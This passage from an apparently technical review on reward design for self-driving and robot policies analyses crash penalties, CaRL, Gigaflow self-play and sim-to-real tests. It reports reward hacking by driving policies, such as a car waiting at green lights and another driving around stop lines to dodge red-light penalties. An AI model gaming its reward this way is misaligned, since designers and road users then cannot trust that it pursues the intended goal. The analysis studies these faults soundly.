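The human figure is rough because the researchers multiplied the crash risk of that age group by an estimate of the effect of alcohol. They also assumed a route length for several papers, often one kilometre. But neither assumption is likely to be wrong by a factor of 2,000. A fairer objection is that one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where crashes hurt no one. Without it, six of the remaining eight rewards scored the crash above the parked car, and none of the eight met the standard set by drunk teenage drivers.

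The audit covers papers published by about 2020, so it is a baseline for later work and doesn't show how common these faults are now. It also tests rewards rather than trained policies, and a policy may drive more safely than its reward requires, particularly on a route where careful driving adds little time.

### Why designers keep the penalty small

A large crash penalty can stop the car from learning to drive at all. With a penalty of 500,000 per crash and a reward of 1 per kilometre, a policy that has improved to one crash per 100 kilometres still loses about 5,000 per kilometre. Staying parked would score far better, so the car may learn to do that and never get the practice it needs to improve.

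Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a lenient reward. They argue that a car that crashes that often should stay parked, and that the designer should solve the learning problem separately. One solution is to begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. Another is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the policy improves, until it reaches the value the designer considers right. The small penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the final policy is optimized for the full penalty.

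This is a reasonable answer in principle, but the researchers did not show that a car can learn under a reward that passes their tests, and left that to later work. The designer must also still choose the final penalty. The researchers suggest expressing everything in money, including safety. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. A designer could instead set a limit on collisions outside the reward, as constrained learning does.

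Many of the low penalties probably result from how designers choose weights. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A designer whose car won't move has a reason to reduce the collision penalty, and may never raise it again. The final weights then reflect what worked for one learning algorithm in one simulator, which may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

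### The car that waited at green lights

In later work on CARLA, designers gave the car much more detailed guidance. One of the most popular agents, Roach, receives a reward at every step for how closely its speed, position and heading match target values set by hand-written rules. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained Roach on a newer and harder version of the simulator's tests and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

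The rules set the target speed to zero at a red light, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward without any risk of a collision. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for five, a car that never moves has the right speed for six-sevenths of the time. If it drives off, it has to deal with traffic to earn the same reward.

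This behaviour appeared after about two million steps of training. Many training runs eventually got past it, but traces remained. One trained car slowed from four metres per second to three as it approached a green light, then accelerated to five once it was through. Jaeger and colleagues presume it was trying to catch the next red.

Like the boat that circled a lagoon, the car had learned to collect a reward indefinitely without making progress. Stopping at a red light is correct, and so is rewarding the car for it at any single moment, but the reward should not have accumulated over time.

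Roach's reward also depended on which lane the route planner chose. The planner scheduled lane changes at fixed points, and the episode ended if the car strayed 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another vehicle was in the way, the car had to either stop on a multi-lane road and wait, or change lanes anyway. It often changed lanes and crashed, though a passenger would not have minded if it had changed lanes 50 metres later.

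### Multiplying progress by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues replaced all this with a reward based on one quantity, the percentage of the route that the car completes at each step:

r_t = RC_t × (p_1 × p_2 × …) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route completed during step t. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward while the car is breaking a less serious rule. T is a penalty equal to 1 if the car collides or runs a red light and 0 otherwise. Both end the episode, as do other serious failures such as leaving the road or taking a wrong turn.

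The factors in CARLA work as follows:

- **Wrong side of the road or pavement:** the factor is 0.
- **Lane position:** it falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking, except at junctions.
- **Speeding:** it falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at eight kilometres per hour above it.
- **Near collisions:** it is 0.5 if the car would hit something within a second at current speeds.
- **Comfort:** it falls by one-twelfth for each of six limits that the car exceeds, such as those on acceleration.

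Suppose the car is driving a one-kilometre route with a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour. At the limit, it covers 0.83 metres in each step of a tenth of a second, so it earns about 0.083 per step. At 34 kilometres per hour it travels farther, but the speeding factor is 0.5, so it earns only about 0.047. If it is also halfway between the lane centre and the marking, it earns half of that.

The car can earn at most 100 for a whole route, so it can't collect more by waiting or driving in circles. Because the reward multiplies progress by the penalties, a stationary car earns nothing, however well it is positioned. Roach's reward instead adds its terms, so a car standing still in the middle of its lane and facing the right way does well on two of them.

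The reward still includes hints, as Knox and colleagues define them. One is for staying near the lane centre, and Jaeger and colleagues say that without it the car drove but ignored lanes. They had to relax this hint in nuPlan, a second simulator built from recordings of real traffic, because a car sometimes needs to move aside for parked vehicles. In nuPlan, the car could drive up to half a metre off-centre without losing any reward.

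### Less guidance and more experience

Earlier researchers had found that simple rewards did not work in traffic, and Jaeger and colleagues at first found the same. They trained cars with each reward and tested them on 36 routes of one to two kilometres with staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

The result depended on the mini-batch size, the number of simulated steps the learning algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the network.

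| Reward | Score with mini-batches of 256 | Score with mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small mini-batches, the detailed reward worked much better than the simple one because it scored the car's speed and position at every step. With the simple reward, a bad lane change might bring no penalty until the car crashed or got stuck several seconds later. The algorithm then had to work out which of many earlier actions had caused the problem, and averaging over more steps made that easier.

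It is less clear why the larger mini-batches ruined Roach. On many routes the car did not drive, which gave it good scores for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging removed the random variation that would have moved the policy away from this behavior. But if the total number of steps stayed the same, larger mini-batches also meant fewer network updates. By the end of training the car had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so it might have improved with more training.

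The best results for the two rewards, 38 and 34, are also close, and the scores for Roach varied by about seven points between training runs. At this scale, the experiment shows that a simple reward can work in traffic, but it is only weak evidence that a simple reward works better.

The large gain came when Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million and the mini-batch size to 16,384. The score rose from 31 to 64. (It started at 31 and not 38 because they had changed what the car could see.) At ten steps per simulated second, the car's driving experience grew from less than 12 days to almost a year. The longer training took a week on eight graphics processors.

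CaRL's final score was 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings, but the reward accounts for only part of that lead. Better training settings raised Roach's score to 34 without changing its reward. The other 30 points came from a combination of the new reward, more training experience, and changes to the network and its input. The researchers did not report training with Roach's reward for 300 million steps, though performance with that reward collapsed when mini-batches were larger, which suggests that such a run would have been hard to do efficiently.

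A rule-based planner called PDM-Lite still scored higher, at 73. It had the unusual advantage of advance information on which hazards were coming and some of their details, along with special rules for handling them. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 kilometres per hour against CaRL's 16.4. CaRL also had privileged information, such as the exact positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, but no information about what they were scripted to do in the test.

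The designer therefore has to choose between detailed hints and a simple reward. Detailed hints let a car learn from relatively little driving, but someone has to write the rules, and the car may exploit mistakes in them. A simple reward leaves more for the car to discover, which is practical in a simulator that can run 128 copies of a town at once. On a real road, most of a year of continuous driving would be expensive even without a crash.

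### A hint in the picture

Removing a hint from the reward may not stop the car from following it. CaRL's reward let the car choose its own lane, but the car still followed the planner's lane most of the time, because its input included a map with the planned route drawn on it. Following this route was an easy way to steer, so the car had little reason to learn from the lane markings.

Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside junctions and widened the area the car could see. The car collided with other vehicles less often, partly because it could now choose when to change lanes. But it took more wrong turns, and its score after 10 million training steps fell from 41 to 31. Longer training recovered much of that loss. So a sub-goal shown to the policy as information can have the same advantages and drawbacks as one that earns a reward, and the policy needs more training without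 it.

### CaRL and the parked car

CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' simpler test because it ranks a car that crashes halfway above one that stays parked. The car that crashes earns up to 50 for progress and loses only 1 for the collision, while the parked car earns nothing. On a one-kilometre route, the collision penalty equals the reward for ten metres of progress. The benchmark's driving score has the same fault, since it gives some credit for completing half a route with a collision and none for staying parked.

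Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that a car just beginning to learn would not lose reward for trying to drive. They also point out that their reward and the driving score have the same best possible outcome, a complete route without infractions. This is true, but a policy that scores 64 is far from perfect, and what it learns also depends on how the reward ranks imperfect trips. Under this reward, a crash after good progress ranks above a safe refusal. The penalty could rise during training, as Knox and colleagues propose.

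In nuPlan, scenes last 15 seconds, and a car that completed its route early could earn no more reward, so it drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. To correct this, the researchers gave 60% of the total reward for surviving each step and 40% for progress. A car that stands still for the whole scene now earns 60% of the total, while one that crashes halfway through both the scene and the route earns about 50%. The reward therefore passes the simpler test, but the finer test still gives less than one route length per crash.

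The nuPlan results also complicate the case against adding rewards together. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when other traffic replayed recorded movements and 90.6 when the traffic reacted to the car. Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version that added rewards for speed, comfort and avoiding near collisions to the reward for progress, using the benchmark's weights. It scored 93.9 and 93.1, slightly ahead of the best rule-based planner, but it had twice as much training as the first version.

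In early experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse because cars learned to stay still. In nuPlan, cars start at the recorded human driver's speed, so they can't begin by standing still, and replayed traffic may hit them if they stop. The way an episode starts can therefore affect whether a reward teaches cars to stay still.

More simulated driving can improve safety only up to a point. At CaRL's final average speed, 300 million steps cover about 137,000 kilometres. A policy that crashed once every 500,000 kilometres would probably not crash at all in that distance. Once a policy drives that well, ordinary practice includes almost no crashes to penalise, so designers have to stage dangerous situations, as the CARLA tests do.

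### Parking without freezing

Parking shows the same conflict between progress and caution. In *Optimal Reward Shaping*, Özkaya and Gauger (2026) trained a simulated car to park between two others while traffic passed. They write that if the collision penalty is too small, the car will crash to get a little closer to the space. If the penalty is too large, the car becomes a "cautious coward" that freezes or manoeuvres safely outside the parking area.

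Sub-goals can also lead to the wrong behavior if they apply too early. A car penalized for facing the wrong way while it is still far from the space may spin on the spot. Özkaya and Gauger therefore apply the penalty for a wrong angle only once most of the car is inside the parking lane. Until then, the reward depends mainly on distance and on how much of the car is in the lane.

The reward for entering the lane has two parts:

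w_1 × C_t + w_2 × (C_t − C_{t−1})

where C is the share of the car inside the lane. The second part rewards the car for moving in and takes the reward back if it moves out, much like potential-based shaping without the discount factor. The first part pays the car at every step simply for being there. With the largest weight the researchers allowed and their discount factor of 0.99, staying in the lane indefinitely is worth up to 100, before any penalties. The reward for finishing has to outweigh this.

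Özkaya and Gauger use an optimisation program to set such balances. It adjusts 11 settings of the reward and three of the learning algorithm together, trains a car for 10 million steps with each combination, and tests it on 1,000 parking attempts. With up to 500 combinations, the search could use five billion steps, far more than CaRL's training, though in a much simpler simulator. They report that the tuned car parked more successfully and smoothly than cars with untuned settings. This supports tuning the reward and the algorithm together for this task, but doesn't establish that every difficult driving task requires it.

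This is large-scale trial and error, but it avoids one of the problems Knox and colleagues describe, because the program rates every combination by a fixed parking score that is separate from the rewards it adjusts. The score multiplies three measures (distance from the space, angle, and position within the lane), so a car that is close but badly crooked can't score well.

However, the score is zero both after a collision and when the car stops more than 300 pixels, or one and a half car lengths, from the space. The program therefore ranks a car that stops safely that far away no higher than one that hits a parked vehicle. The range it searches for the collision penalty even includes zero. A designer who cared about the other cars would have to make the final score distinguish between these failures, because otherwise the search could choose a reward that treats them the same.

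### Staying close to a recorded drive

Researchers still use hints where simulated experience is hard to obtain. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a car to drive from camera images. Simulated images are slow to generate and may not look real, so the system uses images from recorded drives. It then works out what would happen next on a simple map, where a second model predicts how other road users would react to the car's plan. The car learns which path to take by imitation, and uses reinforcement learning mainly to learn how fast to go.

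The reward adds four terms:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Collision | −50 for a pedestrian, −30 for a vehicle, −10 for a traffic cone |
| Lane markings | −30 for crossing a double solid line, −10 for a single one |
| Progress | 0 to 1 for the share of the planned path completed, at the end only |
| Distance | Minus the distance between the car and its position in the recording |

Compared with the rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit, the collision penalties are large relative to progress. The penalty for hitting a vehicle is 30 times the reward the car can earn by completing its path. But the penalties for crossing lane markings are in the same range, and the penalty for crossing a double line equals the one for hitting a vehicle. These two terms therefore give the car no reason to swerve across a double line to avoid a collision. Separating the choice of path from the choice of speed may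 reduce the harm, since the car mostly uses this reward to decide how fast to drive.

Gao and colleagues added the last term because they found it difficult to write rules for everything a good driver does, such as slowing down for a stop sign. It also discourages freezing, since a stationary car soon falls behind a recorded one that keeps moving. If the distance is in metres, the penalty for being one metre out of place for a single step is as large as the total reward for completing the path. Staying three metres behind the recorded position for ten steps incurs about the same penalty as hitting a vehicle, before discounting.

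This makes matching the recorded driver a sub-goal at every moment. It works well when the driver's choices suit the situation, but it penalises the car for braking earlier or leaving more room than the driver did, even when that would be safer. Roach's hand-written rules had a similar drawback, though a recording at least shows something a driver actually did.

On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests, PerlAD's driving score was 10.29% higher than that of Raw2Drive, an earlier system that learned by driving in a simulator. This result shows that a car can learn to drive competitively without the large amount of live simulation that CaRL used, provided that someone has already recorded good drives for it to follow. It doesn't show how much the distance term contributed, because PerlAD and Raw2Drive differ in much more than their rewards.

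## From simulated traffic to real roads

PerlAD learned from recordings of human drivers, and CaRL practised in CARLA among vehicles that followed hand-written rules. Self-play needs neither recordings nor hand-written traffic rules, because copies of the policy in training drive the other cars. The traffic therefore becomes more skilful as the policy improves. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a later self-play system, describes the Gigaflow project as the most comprehensive demonstration of this approach in driving.

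### What Gigaflow rewards

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a single network to drive every vehicle in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. Each vehicle starts at a random place on a map and has to reach a goal, passing through up to three waypoints. These are the main rewards and penalties, where w is a weight that varies by vehicle.

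| Event | Reward | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the goal | 1 | None (always 1) |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −w per limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |

The vehicle gets credit for reaching a waypoint at any speed, but it must be moving at less than three metres per second when it reaches the final goal. Smaller terms reward the vehicle for keeping to its lane, pointing the right way and continuing to move, and penalise it for reversing and for delay.

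Every vehicle draws new weights at the start of each episode. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving, so it learns to drive cautiously with some weights and recklessly with others. It doesn't receive the weights of the surrounding vehicles, so it has to be ready for a driver who runs red lights or, occasionally, drives against the traffic. To make the traffic still less predictable, the team temporarily blinded up to 5% of vehicles to others and had up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

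This lets the designer choose only the ranges for the weights before training and pick the exact values afterwards, without retraining, rather than settling them by trial and error before the final training run.

Even the most cautious weights are lenient by the standards of Knox and colleagues' audit. The penalty for a collision at ten metres per second is at most 4, equal to the reward for reaching four goals. Leaving aside the smaller terms and discounting, a car that crashed once for every five goals it reached would still receive more reward than a parked car. The trained policy drove far more safely than that, which suggests that a lenient reward can produce careful driving if taking care barely slows progress and training is long enough.

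### Short red lights

The designers also had to adjust the simulated traffic lights to suit the reward. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and a one-minute wait by about 18%.

Suppose a car has a reward of 1 waiting just beyond a red light. If the light stays red for a minute, the car gains by running it whenever the penalty is below about 0.18. With penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cars, nearly a fifth of them would run the light. If the light stayed red for ten seconds, about one in thirty would.

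Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds, so that a car with a substantial penalty for running one would never gain by doing so. They also switched off the small penalty for delay whenever a car was standing still. In the benchmarks, the policy still waited at red lights that lasted much longer. The researchers attribute this to the policy being reactive. The network has no memory, so the length of the wait presumably can't affect its decisions.

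### A billion kilometres of practice

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving, in less than ten days on eight graphics processors. That is more than 10,000 times as far as CaRL's car drove in its longest training run.

Some skills took most of that experience to develop. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. Cars in the left lane still couldn't merge reliably after three million kilometres of training, but after 90 million, every car got through without an incident.

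The network could learn little from much of this driving, because a car on a clear road does about as well as expected whatever small adjustments it makes. The team discarded every step on which the chosen action turned out hardly better or worse than the network had predicted. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled training speed. It also kept rare events such as crashes from being lost among ordinary driving.

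### Gigaflow's scores

The team tested the policy on three sets of benchmarks without training it on any of them. The earlier systems in the table had been trained or hand-designed for the particular benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
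| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

These CARLA tests are older than the one on which CaRL scored 64, so the scores are not comparable. Waymax, a simulator built around recordings from Waymo's vehicles, has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one. They divided the distance driven by the distance the recorded human drivers covered, capped the result at 1, and multiplied it by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road.

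The team also watched recordings of the failures. The policy had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes, and they blamed none on its driving. Nine came from errors in the data, such as another vehicle appearing inside the car. In Waymax they counted 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes and judged that the policy could have avoided five. These are the team's own judgements, though they published the videos.

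In simulation, the policy developed by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove an average of more than three million kilometres between incidents. They compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But every vehicle in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its weights set for safety. The team had also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movements and made each car perceive others as slightly larger than they were. The result shows that the policy is extremely reliable when driving among careful copies of itself, which is much easier than driving among people.

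The policy also doesn't drive quite like a person. It scored 0.62 in a Waymo test of how realistically simulated road users behave, while the best system compared scored 0.66 and recorded humans scored 0.72. Even a policy that left everyone standing still scored 0.50. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because people may be unable to predict what such a car will do. To reduce this divergence, it adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving would.

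Cusumano-Towner and colleagues have not shown that the Gigaflow policy works on a road. They say that all their work took place in simulation and that engineers will need methods for transferring such policies before anyone can make claims about the physical world.

### The same approach on a map of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) adopted Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* because they want to run a self-play policy on a car in Tartu, Estonia. They had not yet done so when they published. They trained in PufferDrive, an openly available simulator, on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes.

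The reward follows Gigaflow's, with random weights for each vehicle. A car receives 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds of driving apart. The penalty for a collision at ten metres per second is at most 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. The researchers had to add a limit on tyre friction to the simulator because early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds.

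The team trained one Deep Sets network, similar to Gigaflow's, and one Transformer, the design behind most language models. Both did far worse than Gigaflow in CARLA.

| CARLA routes | Transformer | Deep Sets | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 29 | 30 | 93 |
| LAV | 17 | 27 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 18 | 92 |

Sisask and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce Gigaflow's scores. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, and the Transformer had 57 years of driving experience compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies were not trained on those maps at all. The gap therefore can't show how much each of these differences contributed to Gigaflow's success. The analysis of the failures is more useful because it links many of them to particular features of the reward.

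### Ways to cross a red light

The Transformer completed 84% of the distance on the Leaderboard routes, not very far below Gigaflow's 97%, but it lost most of its score to traffic violations. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations by hand.

About 84% of the red-light violations came from a mismatch between the rules used in training and those used in the CARLA test. In training, a car was penalised if any part of it was over the stop line while the light was red. The CARLA test also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes. Most of these violations are therefore weak evidence of whether the policy obeys red lights.

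The other 16% were reward hacking. Each stop line in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. A larger penalty wouldn't prevent this, since the car never triggers it. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising the car for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. They are somewhat puzzled that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, since it seems to have modelled the lights in much the same way.

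Stop signs caused a different problem. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so the team gave no penalty for crossing either kind of line. They then watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
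- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy had mostly learned to avoid collisions at junctions, which its reward covered, without learning the rule about signs, which it didn't.

### Variation that the policy could not see

The Tartu team randomised how strongly each car responded to its controls, multiplying every steering and acceleration command by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The network didn't receive these factors, so it had to correct its steering according to how the car moved. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

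This is domain randomisation over a fairly narrow range, and the policy could drive in a second simulator only when trained with it. Gigaflow varied similar factors but gave the network their values. The exact values of such factors aren't always available on a real car, so hiding them in training is closer to what a deployed policy would face.

### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask and colleagues also built test scenes on their own map, which removes the disadvantage of unfamiliar roads. In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, and it moved to the correct lane in 127 of them. Before left turns, though, it usually changed lanes only in the last one to three seconds.

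The cars did not learn to give priority to traffic on the main road. In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene, so the cars were sharing the junction without relying on the markings.

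At crossings, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The researchers count both stopping and driving behind as yielding, for a total of 85%, but a pedestrian might not feel that a car driving behind them had yielded.

A designer could build some of these rules into the reward, for example by penalising the car for passing someone who is waiting to cross. Compliance with others is hard to measure, even in a simulator. Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line, so they can't reward yielding. They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead.

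The random weights worked as intended. About 19% of random pairs of vehicles include at least one with a collision weight below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. The other vehicle's weight made little difference. The researchers say that avoiding a crash takes cooperation, and that one fault of their policies is relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

### Unfamiliar drivers

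Self-play could encourage that reliance, since a policy practises with drivers that react exactly as it would. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduced BehaviorBench to test how policies cope with other kinds of traffic. It includes 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 that require a lot of interaction, such as merging in dense traffic. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane keeping.

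The benchmark's traffic includes copies of a self-play policy and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It also includes a model that imitates human drivers, recorded traffic that doesn't react to the tested car, and a mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious self-play drivers. The scores are averages out of 100 on the interactive scenes.

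| Traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| Imitation of humans | 48.5 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| Recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 | 41.7 |
| Mixed driving styles | 51.5 | 24.6 | 56.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the traffic they trained with, but the scores alone support this less than they appear to. When IDM traffic replaces self-play traffic, the self-play policy's score falls by 22%, but the score of the rule-based planner, which was not trained in any traffic, also falls, by 17%. With recorded traffic, the self-play policy's score falls by 35% and the rule-based planner's by 29%. Much of the drop may occur because IDM and recorded traffic are harder for every car.

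The collision rates are better evidence. The self-play policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, at any checkpoint tested. Its collision rate in IDM traffic was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve, even after 100 billion training steps. Adding rewards for comfort and lane keeping widened the gap. Further training made the policy better at driving with its copies, but not with other drivers.

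This may not apply to Gigaflow to the same extent. Its policy trained for ten times as many steps with many different reward weights, and the cars in its nuPlan and Waymax tests used versions of IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues credit the random weights with producing robust policies, but point out that the designer then has to search for good ranges instead of good weights. They did not test Gigaflow's policy on their benchmark.

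*DriveZero* (2026) compares training with and without self-play more directly. In one version, only the car itself learned. In the other, the same policy also drove up to ten surrounding vehicles, alongside some that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The two versions had similar average scores on six tests, although the self-play version had twice as many training updates. Self-play therefore worked as a training method but gave no consistent advantage in a simulator that already contained other kinds of drivers.

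A reward for caution doesn't always make a driver safer. Distelzweig and colleagues found that their cautious policy collided slightly more often in IDM traffic than their normal one. They suspect that hesitating in dense traffic causes dangerous situations.

### Rules first, learning second

The hybrid planner in the table uses the self-play policy only when a rule-based planner has no acceptable plan. At each step it works as follows:

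1. The rule-based planner proposes 15 ways of continuing along the lane at different speeds.
2. It predicts where the other vehicles will be over the next four seconds, assuming that they keep their current velocities, and scores each proposal.
3. If any proposal scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
4. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy suggests several actions. The planner simulates one second of each, and the car takes the best.

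The hybrid had the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of traffic and scene type. The exception was interactive scenes with self-play traffic, where it scored 0.2 points below the self-play policy. The rule-based planner can't change lanes, so it does badly when something blocks the way. The learned policy is more assertive but drives roughly.

The difference is clearest on nuPlan, where the self-play policy scored 67.2, the rule-based planner 92.1 and the hybrid 92.5. The self-play policy met the comfort criteria in only 39% of scenes because its reward covered goals, collisions and leaving the road but not comfort. On interPlan, a harder benchmark with unusual situations, all three scored between 41 and 44.

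Distelzweig and colleagues say that following a lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve nuPlan, so a high score on it, such as Gigaflow's 93.8, is weak evidence that a policy can negotiate with other drivers. Their own benchmark does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

### From exact positions to camera images

All the policies in these comparisons receive lists of exact positions and speeds. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors can supply such information, and that self-play relies on it because the simulators have to be extremely fast. Gigaflow's policy received data on only a limited number of nearby vehicles, and the team distorted some of that data, but they did not model one vehicle hiding another. Sisask and colleagues assumed that their policies had perfect observation. They think a perfect map of Tartu is realistic but perfect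 detection of everything on its streets is not.

One solution is to draw simple pictures of the simulated scene from the driver's viewpoint. *Pictura* notes that boxes and lines are enough to represent the road users and lanes, and that a graphics processor can draw them quickly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains policies on images in self-play, but at this stage it replaces reinforcement learning with DAgger, a form of imitation. A student policy drives, and a teacher shows what it should have done in the situations it encountered. This takes less experience than reinforcement learning, which matters because networks that process images are much slower to train. The student never receives the reward, so it would pick up any loophole in the teacher's reward by imitating the teacher.

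### A van in Madison

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, put a policy trained in CARLA on a full-size electric Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. The van followed another car, avoided an obstacle and dealt with a stop sign. The team used no real-world driving data to train the policy and needed only about 30 minutes to calibrate the system for the van. They call the drives a proof of concept, and the result is best read that way because the three situations are a narrow sample of city driving.

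The policy's reward combined a task reward, such as a penalty for collisions, with a score from a model that compares images with written descriptions of good and bad driving. On the van, the policy no longer needed the reward or the model.

It still needed the inputs it had learned to use. In CARLA, it had received an exact overhead map of its surroundings, but the van had only one forward-facing camera. Huang and colleagues used an existing image-recognition network to label the road, vehicles and other objects in each image, then projected the labels onto the ground to produce a similar map. This map is noisier than the one in CARLA, covers less of the surroundings and is missing anything the camera can't see.

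The policy's output also had to change, because the same steering command turns a van and a simulated car by different amounts. The policy learned to output physical quantities, which a separate program converted into commands for the vehicle. The team introduced the new outputs and the imperfect maps one after the other during training. Without these adaptations, the original policy did much worse in simulation with maps like the van's.

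Their analysis separates errors in sensing and vehicle dynamics from differences in routes and traffic complexity. Their method closes the gap in sensing and dynamics without any training on real roads. It doesn't prepare the policy for kinds of junctions or behaviour missing from the simulator, which were the main difficulty for the self-play policies.

The policy also took a list of upcoming waypoints as input, both in simulation and on real roads, where a satellite navigation route supplied them.

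### A virtual car to follow

*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a policy on MuCAR-4, an autonomous car at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The car drove a 1.9-kilometre route on the university's closed test area at up to 11 metres per second (about 40 kilometres per hour). A person had driven the route beforehand to record the path and speeds the car should follow.

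The reward in training included a term for progress,

R_progress × min(v, v_max) × ΔT

where v is the car's speed, v_max is the highest speed allowed at that point and ΔT is the length of a step. With a limit of ten metres per second and steps of a tenth of a second, a car at the limit gets credit for one metre per step. At 12 metres per second it still gets credit for only one metre and also incurs a penalty for speeding. Because the formula uses speed and not position, a car could earn this reward while driving away from the path, so a separate penalty for straying has to prevent that. Other terms penalise strong or sudden changes in steering and acceleration.

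Steinecker and colleagues trained the policy on a simple geometric model of a car rather than simulating the tyres accurately, since tyre behaviour changes with temperature, load and road surface. They then trained a second network to predict the next four seconds of the policy's driving. On the test track, a virtual car followed this plan, and a conventional controller made the real car follow the virtual one. The virtual car paused for a step if the real car fell too far behind, and took two steps at once if the real car got ahead.

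The researchers report that the policy transferred to the real car without further training. The real car normally ran about a tenth of a second behind the virtual one, and two-tenths at most, which is between one and two metres at top speed. This delay matters little on an empty track, but it leaves less room to stop when a pedestrian steps out.

The policy received no information about other road users, so the test measured only how well it could follow a path. It received precise positions from satellite navigation and motion sensors, which avoided most of the difficulties of relying on a single camera, as Huang and colleagues did. The policy controlled the virtual car, so the reward had never scored how a real car moved. The conventional controller was responsible for keeping the real car on the path.

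## Rewarding the steps of a task for an assistant robot

Unlike the policies on the test vehicles in Madison and Munich, a household robot's policy may keep learning in the real world, from clothes and dishes. Practising on real objects is useful because simulators poorly reproduce how cloth and cardboard bend. But this training requires a way to judge each attempt, often from little more than camera images.

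### A shirt in four stages

Suppose a robot has to take a crumpled T-shirt out of a box, flatten it on a table, fold it and put it in a corner. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, called a reward model, to estimate from camera images and joint positions how much of this task is complete.

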